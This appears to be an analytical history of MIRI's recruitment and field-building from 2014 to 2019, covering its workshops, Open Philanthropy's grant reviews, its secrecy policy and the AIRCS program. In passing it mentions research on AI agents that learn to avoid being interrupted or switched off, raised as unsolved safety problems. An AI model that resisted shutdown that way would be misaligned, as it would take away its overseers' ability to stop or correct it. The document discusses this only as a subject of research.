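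MIRI hired six research fellows in 2014 and 2015, all of whom had already attended one of its workshops. Taylor first came in April 2013 and joined in August 2015. Andrew Critch also joined more than two years after his first workshop, but he had co-founded CFAR and so already belonged to the community. Abram Demski first attended in July 2013, and MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) announced that he had accepted a post and would start after finishing his doctorate. The workshops seem to have worked as a long trial period in which a mathematician and MIRI could find out whether they suited each other.

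Nate Soares is a better example of someone whose career a workshop may have changed. He was working at Google when he attended his first workshop in December 2013, joined MIRI about four months later, and was running it by the summer of 2015. But anyone who spends a week on the Löbian obstacle is already unusually interested in the subject, so even in his case it is hard to say how much the workshop added.

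In July 2015 MIRI could afford one more researcher, or possibly two. That summer 258 donors gave $629,123. When MIRI (2015) announced that it would hire Bárász and Garrabrant, it credited both the workshops, which had found the candidates, and the fundraiser, which could pay their salaries. People who donated in 2015 were therefore helping to expand the research team, even if they mainly admired MIRI's recruiting.

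At other times MIRI had the money but no suitable person. A Berkeley centre awarded MIRI $75,000 for a project with Stuart Russell, but according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), it had to cancel the project because it could not fill the research post in time. This supports MIRI's view that people were scarce and recruiting was therefore worthwhile. It also suggests that three years of workshops had not produced many people who were ready to start.

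### The 2016 colloquium

MIRI and FHI co-hosted the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI at MIRI's office in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June 2016. MIRI had planned to invite a handful of professors for the summer but decided instead to host many more people for shorter visits. Over 50 people from 25 institutions attended, with an average of 15 there each day.

The weekly themes were, in order, transparency (whether people can understand what goes on inside an AI system), robustness, how to specify what people want a system to do, and how AI systems behave towards one another. According to MIRI, talks ran from Wednesday to Friday and group work took place at weekends, with almost nothing scheduled on Mondays and Tuesdays to leave time for conversation. The four workshops drew 20, 14, 20 and 20 participants, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*.

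The speakers had more standing in the AI profession than MIRI's usual workshop guests. Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave the opening talk. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society, and Francesca Rossi, president of the main international AI conference, also spoke. The event was unusual for an institute known for avoiding work on current AI systems, and a donor who disliked agent foundations would probably have preferred it to anything else MIRI did in these years.

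Several participants later held senior posts in AI safety:

| Participant | Earlier connection with safety research | A later post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | MIRI workshops in 2013 and 2015 | Co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team |
| Owain Evans | MIRI workshop in August 2015 | Head of the research group Truthful AI |
| David Krueger | Not on MIRI's earlier workshop lists | Research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute |
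| Paul Christiano | Five MIRI workshops from 2012 to 2014 | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Worked with Russell on AI systems that accept correction | Professor at MIT leading an alignment group |

This is an impressive list for a three-week event, but it is very little evidence of what the event caused. Four of the five were already working on the subject or had spent time with people who were. Leike came to the colloquium from FHI, one of the few places that employed people to think about AI risk. MIRI had set out to gather "safety-conscious AI scientists", so it is no surprise that its guests later did safety work.

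The table also leaves out the rest of the 50. In 2026 it is easy to pick out the participants who became well known, but nobody has traced the ones who went back to their old research and never thought about safety again.

Suppose ten of the 50 colloquium guests later led safety teams. If all ten would have done so anyway, the colloquium created no leaders, and if only five would have, it created five. The attendance list would be the same in both cases, so we would need to know what similar people who didn't attend went on to do. MIRI took applications for the colloquium and the fellowships, so it could have compared people it narrowly accepted with people it narrowly turned down, or asked everyone about their plans beforehand and again two years later. Its reviews of 2015 and 2016 contain no such comparison. With 14 fellows or 50 colloquium guests, the result would have been noisy, but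 still better evidence than a list of names.

At the colloquium, Krueger, Evans and four others helped build test problems for OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for training and comparing AI agents. Some of the problems concerned interruptibility, meaning whether people can stop an agent without the agent learning to avoid being stopped. MIRI also reported that the event had started new collaborations between researchers who had never met or had only talked remotely. These effects are small, but the colloquium very probably caused them, and they are the kind that community anchoring is supposed to produce.

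MIRI must share the credit even for these with its co-host, FHI, which described the colloquium in its own account of its work.

### Fewer than five people

In July 2015 Soares wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that a year earlier "fewer than five people were working on the AI alignment challenge full-time". If this is right, a single full-time recruit would have enlarged the field by at least a quarter.

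The figure depends on a narrow definition. By the spring of 2014 MIRI had three full-time researchers, Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein, so Soares was allowing for at most one elsewhere. He must have left out people at FHI who divided their time between alignment and other questions, and academics who worked on making software reliable without considering superintelligence. A looser definition would make the field larger and MIRI's contribution to it smaller. MIRI was also about to launch a fundraiser, and a tiny field made a better case for giving. Still, nobody seems to have counted more than a handful of full-time researchers at the time, and the figure is probably about right for the kind of work MIRI had in mind.

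Besides Yudkowsky, 34 people attended MIRI's workshops in 2013. By the middle of 2014, two of them, Soares and Fallenstein, were working at MIRI, and by Soares's figure hardly any of the others could have been working full-time on alignment. LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch joined MIRI in 2015, bringing the total to five out of 34, or about 15%, after two and a half years. This is a respectable rate for workshops that mostly lasted about a week, even if some of the five would have joined anyway. But most people who attended a MIRI workshop kept their old careers for at least the next few years.

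The field's growth in 2015 also had other causes. Soares placed the turning point at a conference in Puerto Rico that January, where the Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers together with people worried about long-term risk. Elon Musk then donated $10 million for research grants. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the previous summer. MIRI planned its six workshops and the fellowship because it expected the conference to create momentum, so many of that summer's participants were probably responding to Bostrom, Musk or the conference.

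This weakens MIRI's claim to have created the interest, but it strengthens the claim that MIRI helped interested people start work sooner. A mathematician who read *Superintelligence* in early 2015 and wanted to work on the problem had almost nowhere to go. MIRI said it knew of no other research organisation that claimed to specialise in early technical work on alignment. Its workshops and fellowship gave such people something to do within a few months. Without them, many might have waited a year or two for university groups and company teams to begin hiring, and some might have lost interest.

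### MIRI's own assessment

In August 2015, a few weeks after the first fellowship, MIRI published an essay on its past and potential impact in response to two readers. Maxwell Fritz, a quantitative trader, agreed that AI was a real concern but had no idea whether MIRI were the right people to work on it. Tristan Tager, a mathematics graduate student, asked what MIRI would do that Google wouldn't.

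MIRI could not point to independent assessments of its research and advised anyone who wanted them to wait. It said that academia was slow and that reviewers had more than once rejected its papers because they found the results interesting but the motivation too strange. As evidence, it offered its publications and its influence on the debate, and it named getting people interested in its research and mission as one of its three main kinds of accomplishment. A sceptical donor did not have to judge a theorem about self-trust to see that MIRI had interested people such as Jaan Tallinn. The lack of independent assessments therefore probably made the argument from side benefits more attractive. But the essay did not estimate how many people MIRI had interested, or how many of them had changed careers.

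MIRI also wrote that it had changed from an organisation that worked mainly on "movement growth" into one that "focuses solely on novel technical research". Read literally, this meant donors could no longer expect the accomplishment MIRI had just listed. In practice, MIRI had mostly stopped trying to persuade the general public but was still building a movement among mathematicians and computer scientists. That summer it had run six introductory workshops and a fellowship for newcomers, and elsewhere in the essay it said that it wanted to recruit specialists from outside its own circles and to interest other research groups in alignment.

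The confusion matters for a donor trying to predict what the next dollar would fund. In August 2016 MIRI again made growing the field an explicit aim and said it intended to host more workshops for academics from different disciplines. By March 2017 it still called these events a priority, but a lower one than before. A donor who gave at the end of 2016 to fund more workshops would have been supporting an organisation that was already losing interest in them.

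## 2016–2017: Open Philanthropy funds MIRI despite doubts about its research

In September 2016 MIRI (2016) announced its largest grant so far, $500,000 from the Open Philanthropy Project, as Open Philanthropy was then called. The project was a joint initiative of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Four years earlier, its director, Holden Karnofsky, had published GiveWell's case against donating to MIRI. His staff had now examined MIRI's mathematics in detail and still doubted that it would help. They recommended the grant anyway and explained why at length, so we can see how much weight they gave the side benefits and what evidence they had.

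### Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky had once treated the silence of AI experts as evidence against MIRI. He assumed that any important subject had experts, and that the experts on this one had good objections they were not bothering to publish. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how he gave up this view. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know more people in machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no interest in MIRI's subject, or feared it would make them look unserious, but did not necessarily have an argument against it.

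The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind more than anything else. He had skimmed the book before it came out and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem, and Karnofsky found the critics' arguments weak. He saw no AI researcher make his own argument that advanced AI might be a tool rather than an agent. After hearing reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, he decided that AI researchers had no strong unstated objections.

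He had been waiting to hear from experts, but concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He now credited the community around MIRI with "genuine early insight and impact". He also thought MIRI was better run than in 2012.

This gave Karnofsky a reason to value MIRI apart from its theorems, because people who notice one important problem years before everyone else may notice another. It was not a judgement on agent foundations, since MIRI could be right that the problem mattered and wrong about how to solve it. Karnofsky wrote that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is give open-ended support to people and communities who share the philanthropist's values. But one success is weak evidence that a group will have a second, and he admitted that it was too early to say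 how much effective altruism organisations had accomplished.

He had also become less insistent on measurement. When he started GiveWell, he thought charities rarely did much good unless they could try something, see the result and adjust. By 2016 he accepted less formal signs of progress, such as an organisation's ability to hire impressive people or get the attention of important ones. When he approved the 2016 grant, he did not hold MIRI to the standard of evidence he had demanded of community-builders in 2012.

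### The research review

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all from the agent foundations program. Four were about logical uncertainty, meaning how confident to be in unproven mathematical statements. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what one more researcher would contribute, which is the right question for a donor, but it considered only their contribution to research.

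Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Two of them reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote outside reviews. The remaining result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

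The reviewers generally thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper on theorem-proving software, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that the problems were crucial, and strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That last judgment has held up, since deep learning has driven nearly all AI progress since then.

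The reviews did not surprise MIRI much. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) published the predictions he had sent beforehand. He gave outside reviewers a 20% chance of calling one of the logical uncertainty papers good and an 8% chance for another. He gave the theorem-proving paper, which did best in the reviews, a 10% chance.

Soares agreed that neither of the two logical uncertainty papers was very compelling by itself. One described a method that respects logical relations, so that if two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to no more than 1. The other described a method that learns from patterns, so that after enough digits of pi, it assigns a distant digit the same probability of being a 3 as a 5. The simplest ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical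 induction. The outside reviewers had not seen that result, so MIRI had some reason to think they had undervalued the steps towards it.

A researcher who donated to MIRI that winter called the comparison with a graduate student unfair. The donor knew the mathematics doctoral students at Oxford and thought MIRI's output might match that of some of the most talented students there. The donor also argued that much of MIRI's contribution was to state the problems precisely, and that the solutions can be easy once that is done. One of the advisors replied that the reviewers had considered this, and quoted an outside reviewer who doubted that MIRI had chosen the right definitions. The donor accepted much of the reply but still gave MIRI more benefit of the doubt than Open Philanthropy had.

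Yudkowsky made a bolder defence in an email that Soares included with his comments. He expected much of the good to come from getting more people to see that a problem is unsolved. For example, he said, people joke that an AI might attack whoever is holding its off switch, but few realise that nobody knows how to design a machine that is indifferent to being switched off. He expected simple ideas like this to decide "the battle for the hearts of future grad students".

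If Yudkowsky was right, reviewers who asked how hard the theorems were had missed the main benefit, and the side benefit of recruitment was part of the research's purpose. In that case, the papers should have interested the computer scientists who read them. One outside reviewer was "quite enthusiastic" about the general area but not excited by the particular problems MIRI had chosen. That is only one reader, but the reviewers were much closer to the audience MIRI needed than its usual workshop guests.

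### The reasons for giving anyway

Because of the review, Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. Some of its reasons for giving anything concerned the research. It thought the reviewers might be wrong, since few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the subject longest, was the most inclined to be optimistic. MIRI had also just begun a second research agenda, on machine learning, which might turn out better.

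The reasons below did not depend on the mathematics succeeding. The last column gives the support that Open Philanthropy offered for each.

| Reason | Past or future | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| More technical people thinking about AI safety | Future | Staff's general impression |
| More variety in how the field approaches the problem | Future | MIRI's unusual pessimism about standard methods |
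| Early account of the value alignment problem | Past | Detailed public writing from 2001 |
| Researchers and effective altruists whom MIRI inspired or assisted | Past, as a guide to the future | "A number" of them, unnamed |
| Early support for CFAR and SPARC | Past, as a guide to the future | Both had become Open Philanthropy grantees |
| Time that senior staff gave to the review | Past | Several times what charities usually spend |

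Open Philanthropy did not say how many people MIRI had recruited, how many more it expected, or what it would cost to recruit them another way. MIRI could have supplied some figures from its workshop lists and hiring. Open Philanthropy also did not discuss the workshops, local groups or summer fellowships among its reasons, although by 2016 these were MIRI's main ways of recruiting people.

Open Philanthropy guessed that safety researchers would do the most good at top AI labs, but thought that MIRI generally did not draw people away from them. This seems plausible for most of MIRI's mathematicians, who had little experience of machine learning. However, the new recruits would be working on the agenda that Open Philanthropy doubted. Adding them was a benefit only if they later moved to more useful problems, influenced people who worked on such problems, or proved the reviewers wrong about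 the agenda.

The case for variety has the same difficulty. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents were more likely than most of the field did, and Open Philanthropy wanted somebody to study how the standard approaches might fail. Such research is useful if the people using those approaches pay attention to it, but MIRI had limited contact with mainstream academia. Open Philanthropy listed this as a problem on the same page.

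The reward for writing about value alignment is the clearest of the six, because it required no forecast. But we can't tell from it how large the reward should be, or whether MIRI should receive it again the next year.

By contrast, Open Philanthropy took MIRI's help to other people and organisations, together with the early writing, as evidence that MIRI would do further good in ways that were hard to anticipate. This is the weakest step in the argument, because in 2013 MIRI gave up most of the work that led to CFAR and SPARC. The summer fellowships would have been better evidence because MIRI was still running them.

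Open Philanthropy paid MIRI for taking part in the review as a courtesy, much as GiveWell already did with charities. It wrote that this courtesy would not justify the full grant. It also expected to ask MIRI's staff for much more of their time, for advice and to discuss its concerns about MIRI.

### A figure between nothing and $1.5 million

Open Philanthropy said it could have defended any figure between $0 and $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 as the amount that would best signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding. It expected to give similar amounts to academic researchers in the field who were good but not among the very best. It added that MIRI's research alone was not necessarily worth as much as theirs, but that MIRI's "other positive impact" contributed substantially to its overall value.

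This is the plainest statement of the secondary rationale by any large funder of MIRI. Open Philanthropy used the weak version of the argument but never divided the $500,000 between the research and the side benefits. The side benefits might have accounted for $100,000 or $400,000, so no later result could show that Open Philanthropy had overestimated them.

The extra money was also unlikely to produce more of the side benefits. The larger grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. At that rate, $500,000 would pay for one or two. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. He said he would put any money beyond that into prizes for solving open technical problems.

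That autumn, MIRI told donors that raising $1 million or more would make it more confident about spending extra time on academic outreach, growing the field and training possible collaborators. It raised $589,248, less than its basic target of $750,000, though later gifts made up the difference. Some donors may have given less because of the critical review, or because they expected Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI. If so, part of the grant only replaced money that other donors would have given.

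### The researchers MIRI put off

Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI had done harm. MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", which had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem, or unwilling to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy also knew of unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff that carried similar risks, and it thought more harm of this kind was possible.

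Open Philanthropy also gave no figures or examples to support its belief that MIRI had put off machine learning researchers. But the harm may have fallen on the people who mattered most, because Open Philanthropy thought safety research would be most effective when closely tied to the latest machine learning. MIRI's recruits were mostly mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

MIRI could also put off people from a much larger group than it could ever hire. To take invented numbers, if 5,000 machine learning researchers had heard of the problem, 1% of them would otherwise have been willing to work on it, and MIRI's reputation deterred a tenth of those, the field would have lost five researchers. That is nearly as many as the six research fellows MIRI hired in 2014 and 2015. A donor who wants to count MIRI's recruits therefore has to make some guess about the people it deterred.

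Open Philanthropy's worry is credible for two reasons. Its advisors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford, where they would have heard what their colleagues thought of MIRI. Karnofsky was also surprised that AI researchers took *Superintelligence* seriously, after MIRI had made similar arguments for years without much success. Bostrom's clearer writing and his post at Oxford may both have helped, which suggests that the same message could have reached more people if it hadn't come from MIRI.

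The book's success also suggests that the damage was not permanent. Russell, whom MIRI had reached through its writing and events, became the most prominent academic supporter of work on value alignment. Some of the reluctance probably came from the subject itself, because a professor who warned in 2010 of machines taking over the world would have risked ridicule even without MIRI.

### The advisors' ties to MIRI

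The people who judged MIRI knew it well. Christiano had written papers with its staff, and Open Philanthropy left older papers out of its review partly to avoid judging his work. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had come from FHI, MIRI's partner at Oxford, and shared a house with Karnofsky. Dewey had worked with MIRI before. Amodei and Steinhardt had discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky in 2013. MIRI's former director, Luke Muehlhauser, now worked at Open Philanthropy and donated to MIRI that year, but said he had no part in the grant decision.

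Karnofsky disclosed the shared house in Open Philanthropy's account of his change of mind. He thought his social circle had played a relatively minor part, although some of his contact with the community's views had come through Beckstead.

The advisors criticised the research despite these ties. Eight people without a stated connection to MIRI reviewed its papers, mostly unfavourably. The ties may have mattered more for the claims that MIRI had inspired useful researchers or would do so again, because no comparable outsiders examined them. Open Philanthropy's staff relied on their own knowledge of the community and formed a favourable view.

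The evaluators also had the best knowledge available. Someone who had spent years among the people MIRI influenced could name researchers whom a computer science professor had never met. Some of the evaluators had been influenced by MIRI themselves. Christiano had worked on its problems at its workshops, and Karnofsky had first heard of AI risk through its circle. But people are poor judges of what they would have done without the friends and ideas that shaped their careers. An outsider could have interviewed 20 of MIRI's alumni for far less than the review of the mathematics cost.

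### The 2017 renewal

Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after one year, and that it would probably reassess MIRI more deeply after two. To renew at that point, it would probably need a stronger case for the relevance of the research, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". Under the last condition, MIRI could keep its funding by recruiting people or starting another CFAR, even if its research disappointed. Elsewhere on the page, however, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing for more than two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable, and it did not reconcile the two statements.

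In October 2017, about a year after its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy recommended another of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. It gave two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher whom it described as outstanding and interested in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. Second, it had made several more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI no longer risked looking like an outsized endorsement.

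After the favourable review, Open Philanthropy was more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable, but its advisors' opinions taken together still left it sceptical of the work. It withheld the reviewer's name, and when a reader later asked how it had reached its decision, staff replied that they did not have permission to share the reviewer's reasoning either. In 2016 a sceptic had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. He conceded, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI.

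Open Philanthropy based the amount on its usual practice of providing no more than half of an organisation's funding, so that the organisation would not depend on a single donor. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. MIRI expected to spend most of the grant on salaries for researchers, research engineers and support staff.

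Open Philanthropy now said almost nothing about the side benefits when explaining the grant. It wrote that it would not generally make such a grant to a laboratory because of one good review, and that it gave this review more weight because of the original case for MIRI. It then mentioned MIRI's thoughtfulness, shared values, distinctive perspectives and history of work in the area. It did not mention recruits, CFAR, SPARC or the people MIRI had inspired. It also did not return to the harm to MIRI's reputation or say whether MIRI had become more diplomatic.

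One explanation is that Open Philanthropy no longer needed to cite the side benefits, because it now had a better argument for the research. Its staff may still have believed in those benefits and seen no reason to mention them again. When it added to MIRI's funding in 2019, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. If its staff did still believe in the side benefits, nobody had tested that belief. MIRI had had another year to recruit, and Open Philanthropy did not publish a count of the results.

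Another possibility is that at least one decision-maker had come to think MIRI a weak choice for building the field. Dewey wrote publicly about agent foundations in 2017, before the renewal, and said he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from producing more people who understood both machine learning and the long-term risks. Agent foundations seemed to him much less useful for this than other safety research, because few AI researchers supported it. He argued that a research direction can build the field well only if it is among the most promising available, so a funder should not back unpromising work just because it attracts people.

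Dewey still wanted to fund some agent foundations work. He gave it about a 10% chance of being very helpful, and thought that few other funders or researchers would take it up if MIRI stopped. His reasoning was almost the reverse of the secondary rationale, because he supported MIRI as a neglected long shot in research and counted its effect on the field against it. However, he was judging a research topic, and did not address what the summer fellowships or MIRI's network might achieve for people who never worked on that topic.

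The donor who defended MIRI's mathematics had reached a similar position. A few years earlier, the donor had wanted AI safety to become an established academic field and thought MIRI was badly suited to making that happen. By late 2016 others were building the field, so the donor gave to MIRI for long-term research that those others might neglect. The donor also hoped MIRI's staff would bring its "security mindset" to other groups, but thought the careers charity 80,000 Hours or CFAR might be better for someone who mainly wanted to develop talent.

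The renewal fits Dewey's reasoning better than the reasons from 2016, except in its size. Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size for the purpose and felt ambivalent about paying for it to expand, but Open Philanthropy agreed to support half of a larger budget.

Open Philanthropy also paid for recruitment directly, through a separate $150,000 grant to MIRI for stipends and guidance to programmers and other technical people considering a move into AI safety. MIRI expected each person to need three to six months. The grant was 4% of the size of the 2017 renewal, and a donor could have judged it by counting how many of those people changed careers.

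## 2018–2020: recruitment workshops, unpublished research and larger grants

MIRI began its largest hiring effort around the time Open Philanthropy renewed its support in late 2017. Over the next two years it ran workshops for programmers, enlarged its summer fellowship and paid a few people to retrain. It also stopped publishing most of its new research. The grants it received kept growing, although donors could now learn much more about its recruitment than about the research they were funding.

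### The decision to stop publishing

Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that the institute's research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay internal unless staff specifically decided to release them. MIRI still published some work on agent foundations, so the policy mainly hid its newer projects, for which it was hiring engineers.

Soares worried that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of one rounded number, so users know how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should spread any discovery like that as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered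 the machine learning methods that can. Soares did not know which kind MIRI's ideas would be, and he thought it could take a long time to find out.

He also expected secrecy to help people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not had time to consider, and they reported thinking more freely at private retreats. He did not want them to spend time explaining half-formed ideas to a wide audience, either.

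These reasons are consistent with what MIRI had long believed. Its staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that they were reluctant to publish technical insights, and a donor who fears that MIRI's early outreach sped up AI should welcome the caution. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's decision to keep research unpublished was useful because others could learn from its consequences. But outsiders can't tell whether secret research is going well or badly. Open Philanthropy sent MIRI's papers to eight outside reviewers in 2016, and anyone repeating the exercise in 2019 would have had much less to send.

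The policy probably also made the research less useful for recruiting, because students could not take up problems they had never seen. An engineer who spent two years on a secret project would have little to show a later employer, which matters to a donor who hopes MIRI's recruits will move on to other kinds of safety work.

In the same document, Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence or build up the wider field: "We are simply and only aiming to directly make research progress." He thought outreach could be very valuable, but that most people worried about advanced AI were already doing some form of it, and that MIRI was better suited to working on the problem itself.

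Read literally, this is bad news for anyone who funded MIRI for its side benefits, because it says that MIRI did not intend to produce them. But Soares also invited readers to discuss alignment at one of MIRI's workshops. A few months earlier, MIRI (2018) had written that it ran its programs to meet its hiring goals and, more generally, to increase the number of people doing alignment research. That statement is compatible with Soares's if MIRI saw the workshops mainly as a way of hiring and treated any benefit to other organisations as a bonus.

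### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

MIRI and CFAR held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshop in February 2018 and seven more that year, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Participants spent four days in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the Californian coast, two hours' drive from Berkeley. Attendance was free, and MIRI's page advertising the workshops, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, offered free meals, lodging and travel from anywhere in the world. MIRI looked for people in groups whose way of thinking it liked, such as functional programmers, who write software in a style close to mathematics. The workshops also accepted mathematicians and physicists.

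About half of the teaching was on rationality and half on alignment. In one rationality exercise, called double crux, two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Participants also practised "circling", in which people sit in a group and try to describe what they are feeling at that moment. The alignment half covered forecasting and various proposals for making AI safe, including Paul Christiano's, which differ a good deal from MIRI's. In one session the MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris compared the power of modern computers with rough estimates of the computation done by human brains and by evolution, then asked participants what was wrong with the argument.

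AIRCS workshops usually had about 15 participants and ran about nine times a year, according to CFAR's co-founder Anna Salamon. That implies about 135 places a year, and some 17 workshops and 260 places by the end of 2019. MIRI's research workshops had filled 187 places from 2013 to 2016. The number of individuals at AIRCS was somewhat lower than the number of places, since a few came repeatedly. Edward Kmett, a well-known functional programmer who worked with MIRI, went to eight or ten workshops. He wanted to learn how to talk to other programmers about AI risk without giving them a bad impression of MIRI, which was sensible given that Open Philanthropy had complained about this kind of harm in 2016.

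CFAR published its own count of the results in December 2019:

| AIRCS, February 2018 to December 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| Places filled (estimated above) | About 260 |
| Graduates who took jobs or internships in technical safety research | 12 |
| Cases among these 12 where AIRCS played a "non-trivial causal role" | 9 |
| Graduates hired by MIRI | 6 |

Twelve is about 5% of the places. About 15% of the people who attended MIRI's 2013 workshops had joined its staff by late 2015, but the 2013 attendees were mostly mathematicians with a strong interest in MIRI's problems, while some AIRCS participants had barely heard of AI risk. CFAR (2019) expected more graduates to enter the field later, because the effects of its earlier programs had often taken a couple of years to appear. But three of the 12 had already left, two after internships and one from a full-time job.

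The nine cases rest on CFAR's judgement of its own program. A "non-trivial" role could mean that a workshop persuaded a programmer to give up a career in finance, or that it led him to make an already planned move six months earlier. CFAR admitted that neither it nor the participants could predict well what would have happened otherwise. It said this was a problem even in the clearest cases, and hoped to hire someone to help collect better data.

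Neither organisation published what the workshops cost. MIRI paid the direct expenses and lent some of its researchers, and CFAR spent about a third of its staff time on them. If travel, food and lodging came to, say, $2,500 a person, the 260 places would have cost $650,000, or about $72,000 for each of the nine careers, excluding salaries. That would be cheap for recruiting a researcher who would otherwise never have entered the field, but expensive if the researcher would have entered it a few months later anyway.

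### Whom AIRCS served

In 2018 MIRI described the workshops as aimed at "potential future hires who have strong engineering backgrounds". Late that year MIRI had added two of the ten research staff it was trying to add over two years, and one of them had come through AIRCS. CFAR wrote that it and MIRI had designed the workshops "primarily to benefit MIRI's research programs". Salamon later said that MIRI had sponsored them to recruit for particular projects.

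The results were more evenly divided between MIRI and other organizations. If MIRI's six hires are among the 12 graduates CFAR counted, the other six went elsewhere, and between three and six of the nine careers that AIRCS influenced were outside MIRI. CFAR mentioned graduates at FHI, on OpenAI's alignment team and at Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to use machine learning to help people reason.

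For a donor who sees no value in MIRI's research, this range is the relevant figure. Three to six people over two years is not a negligible gain for a small field, but it is modest for a program that took up a third of another organisation's staff time. CFAR told its own donors that anyone who thought MIRI's work had low value should lower their estimate of CFAR's value too.

CFAR also made a broader claim about all of its workshops. It counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, FHI, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some sort, and workshops had played a non-trivial part in the careers of at least 15. The figure of 15 is more informative, because MIRI's staff helped to run some of the workshops and many of them would have attended one regardless of what brought them into the field.

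But even 15 out of 66, or about 23%, is a large share. If that figure is roughly right, CFAR may be the strongest example of a side benefit of MIRI's early years. MIRI deserves only part of the credit, since CFAR had been a separate organisation for seven years by then.

CFAR guessed that about half of its impact came from effects other than career changes, such as people reasoning better about AI risk and friendships that it would never hear about. This may be true, but a donor would have to take it on trust, as with MIRI's unpublished research.

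### A workshop that was also a job interview

Arthur Milchior, a French logician and programmer, applied to MIRI in 2019 after reading a post in which Shlegeris encouraged software engineers to apply. He took an online quiz and had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. MIRI then invited him to AIRCS and asked him to do a two-day programming test, for which it paid him generously. It planned to decide after the workshop whether to offer him an internship.

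Milchior was therefore practising circling, which he understood as an exercise in honesty about his feelings, among people who might decide whether to hire him. The rationality classes asked participants to work on a real personal problem. One of his biggest was that he needed a job, and the staff helping him think about it could also have solved it. He had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop before he knew MIRI's decision. During a trip to the beach, he told Shlegeris how awkward he found all this. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go ahead for the time being.

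Shlegeris confirmed in a public reply that the workshop had decided the matter. He had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit straight away, but thought he was clever enough to be worth the risk. He agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better, although he believed he had warned applicants about it. He and others said that Milchior had misunderstood some of what he heard, and Milchior accepted that he might have misremembered.

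Salamon replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI, and that she hoped its graduates would follow different careers in AI safety. Workshop staff had similarly told Milchior that some participants might go to CHAI or FHI, and that it would help to have alumni to call on if the field ever needed many more people quickly.

Milchior said he mostly enjoyed himself, and another commenter thought that most people at such events minded the mixture of purposes less than he did. Still, the mixture was a drawback for the field as well as for him. He was unconvinced that the danger was as great as the staff believed. He also wanted to know what MIRI would have a programmer do, but he didn't ask because he thought it would be in bad taste to bring up his application. A participant without an application at stake could have asked, though the nondisclosure policy might have limited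 the answer.

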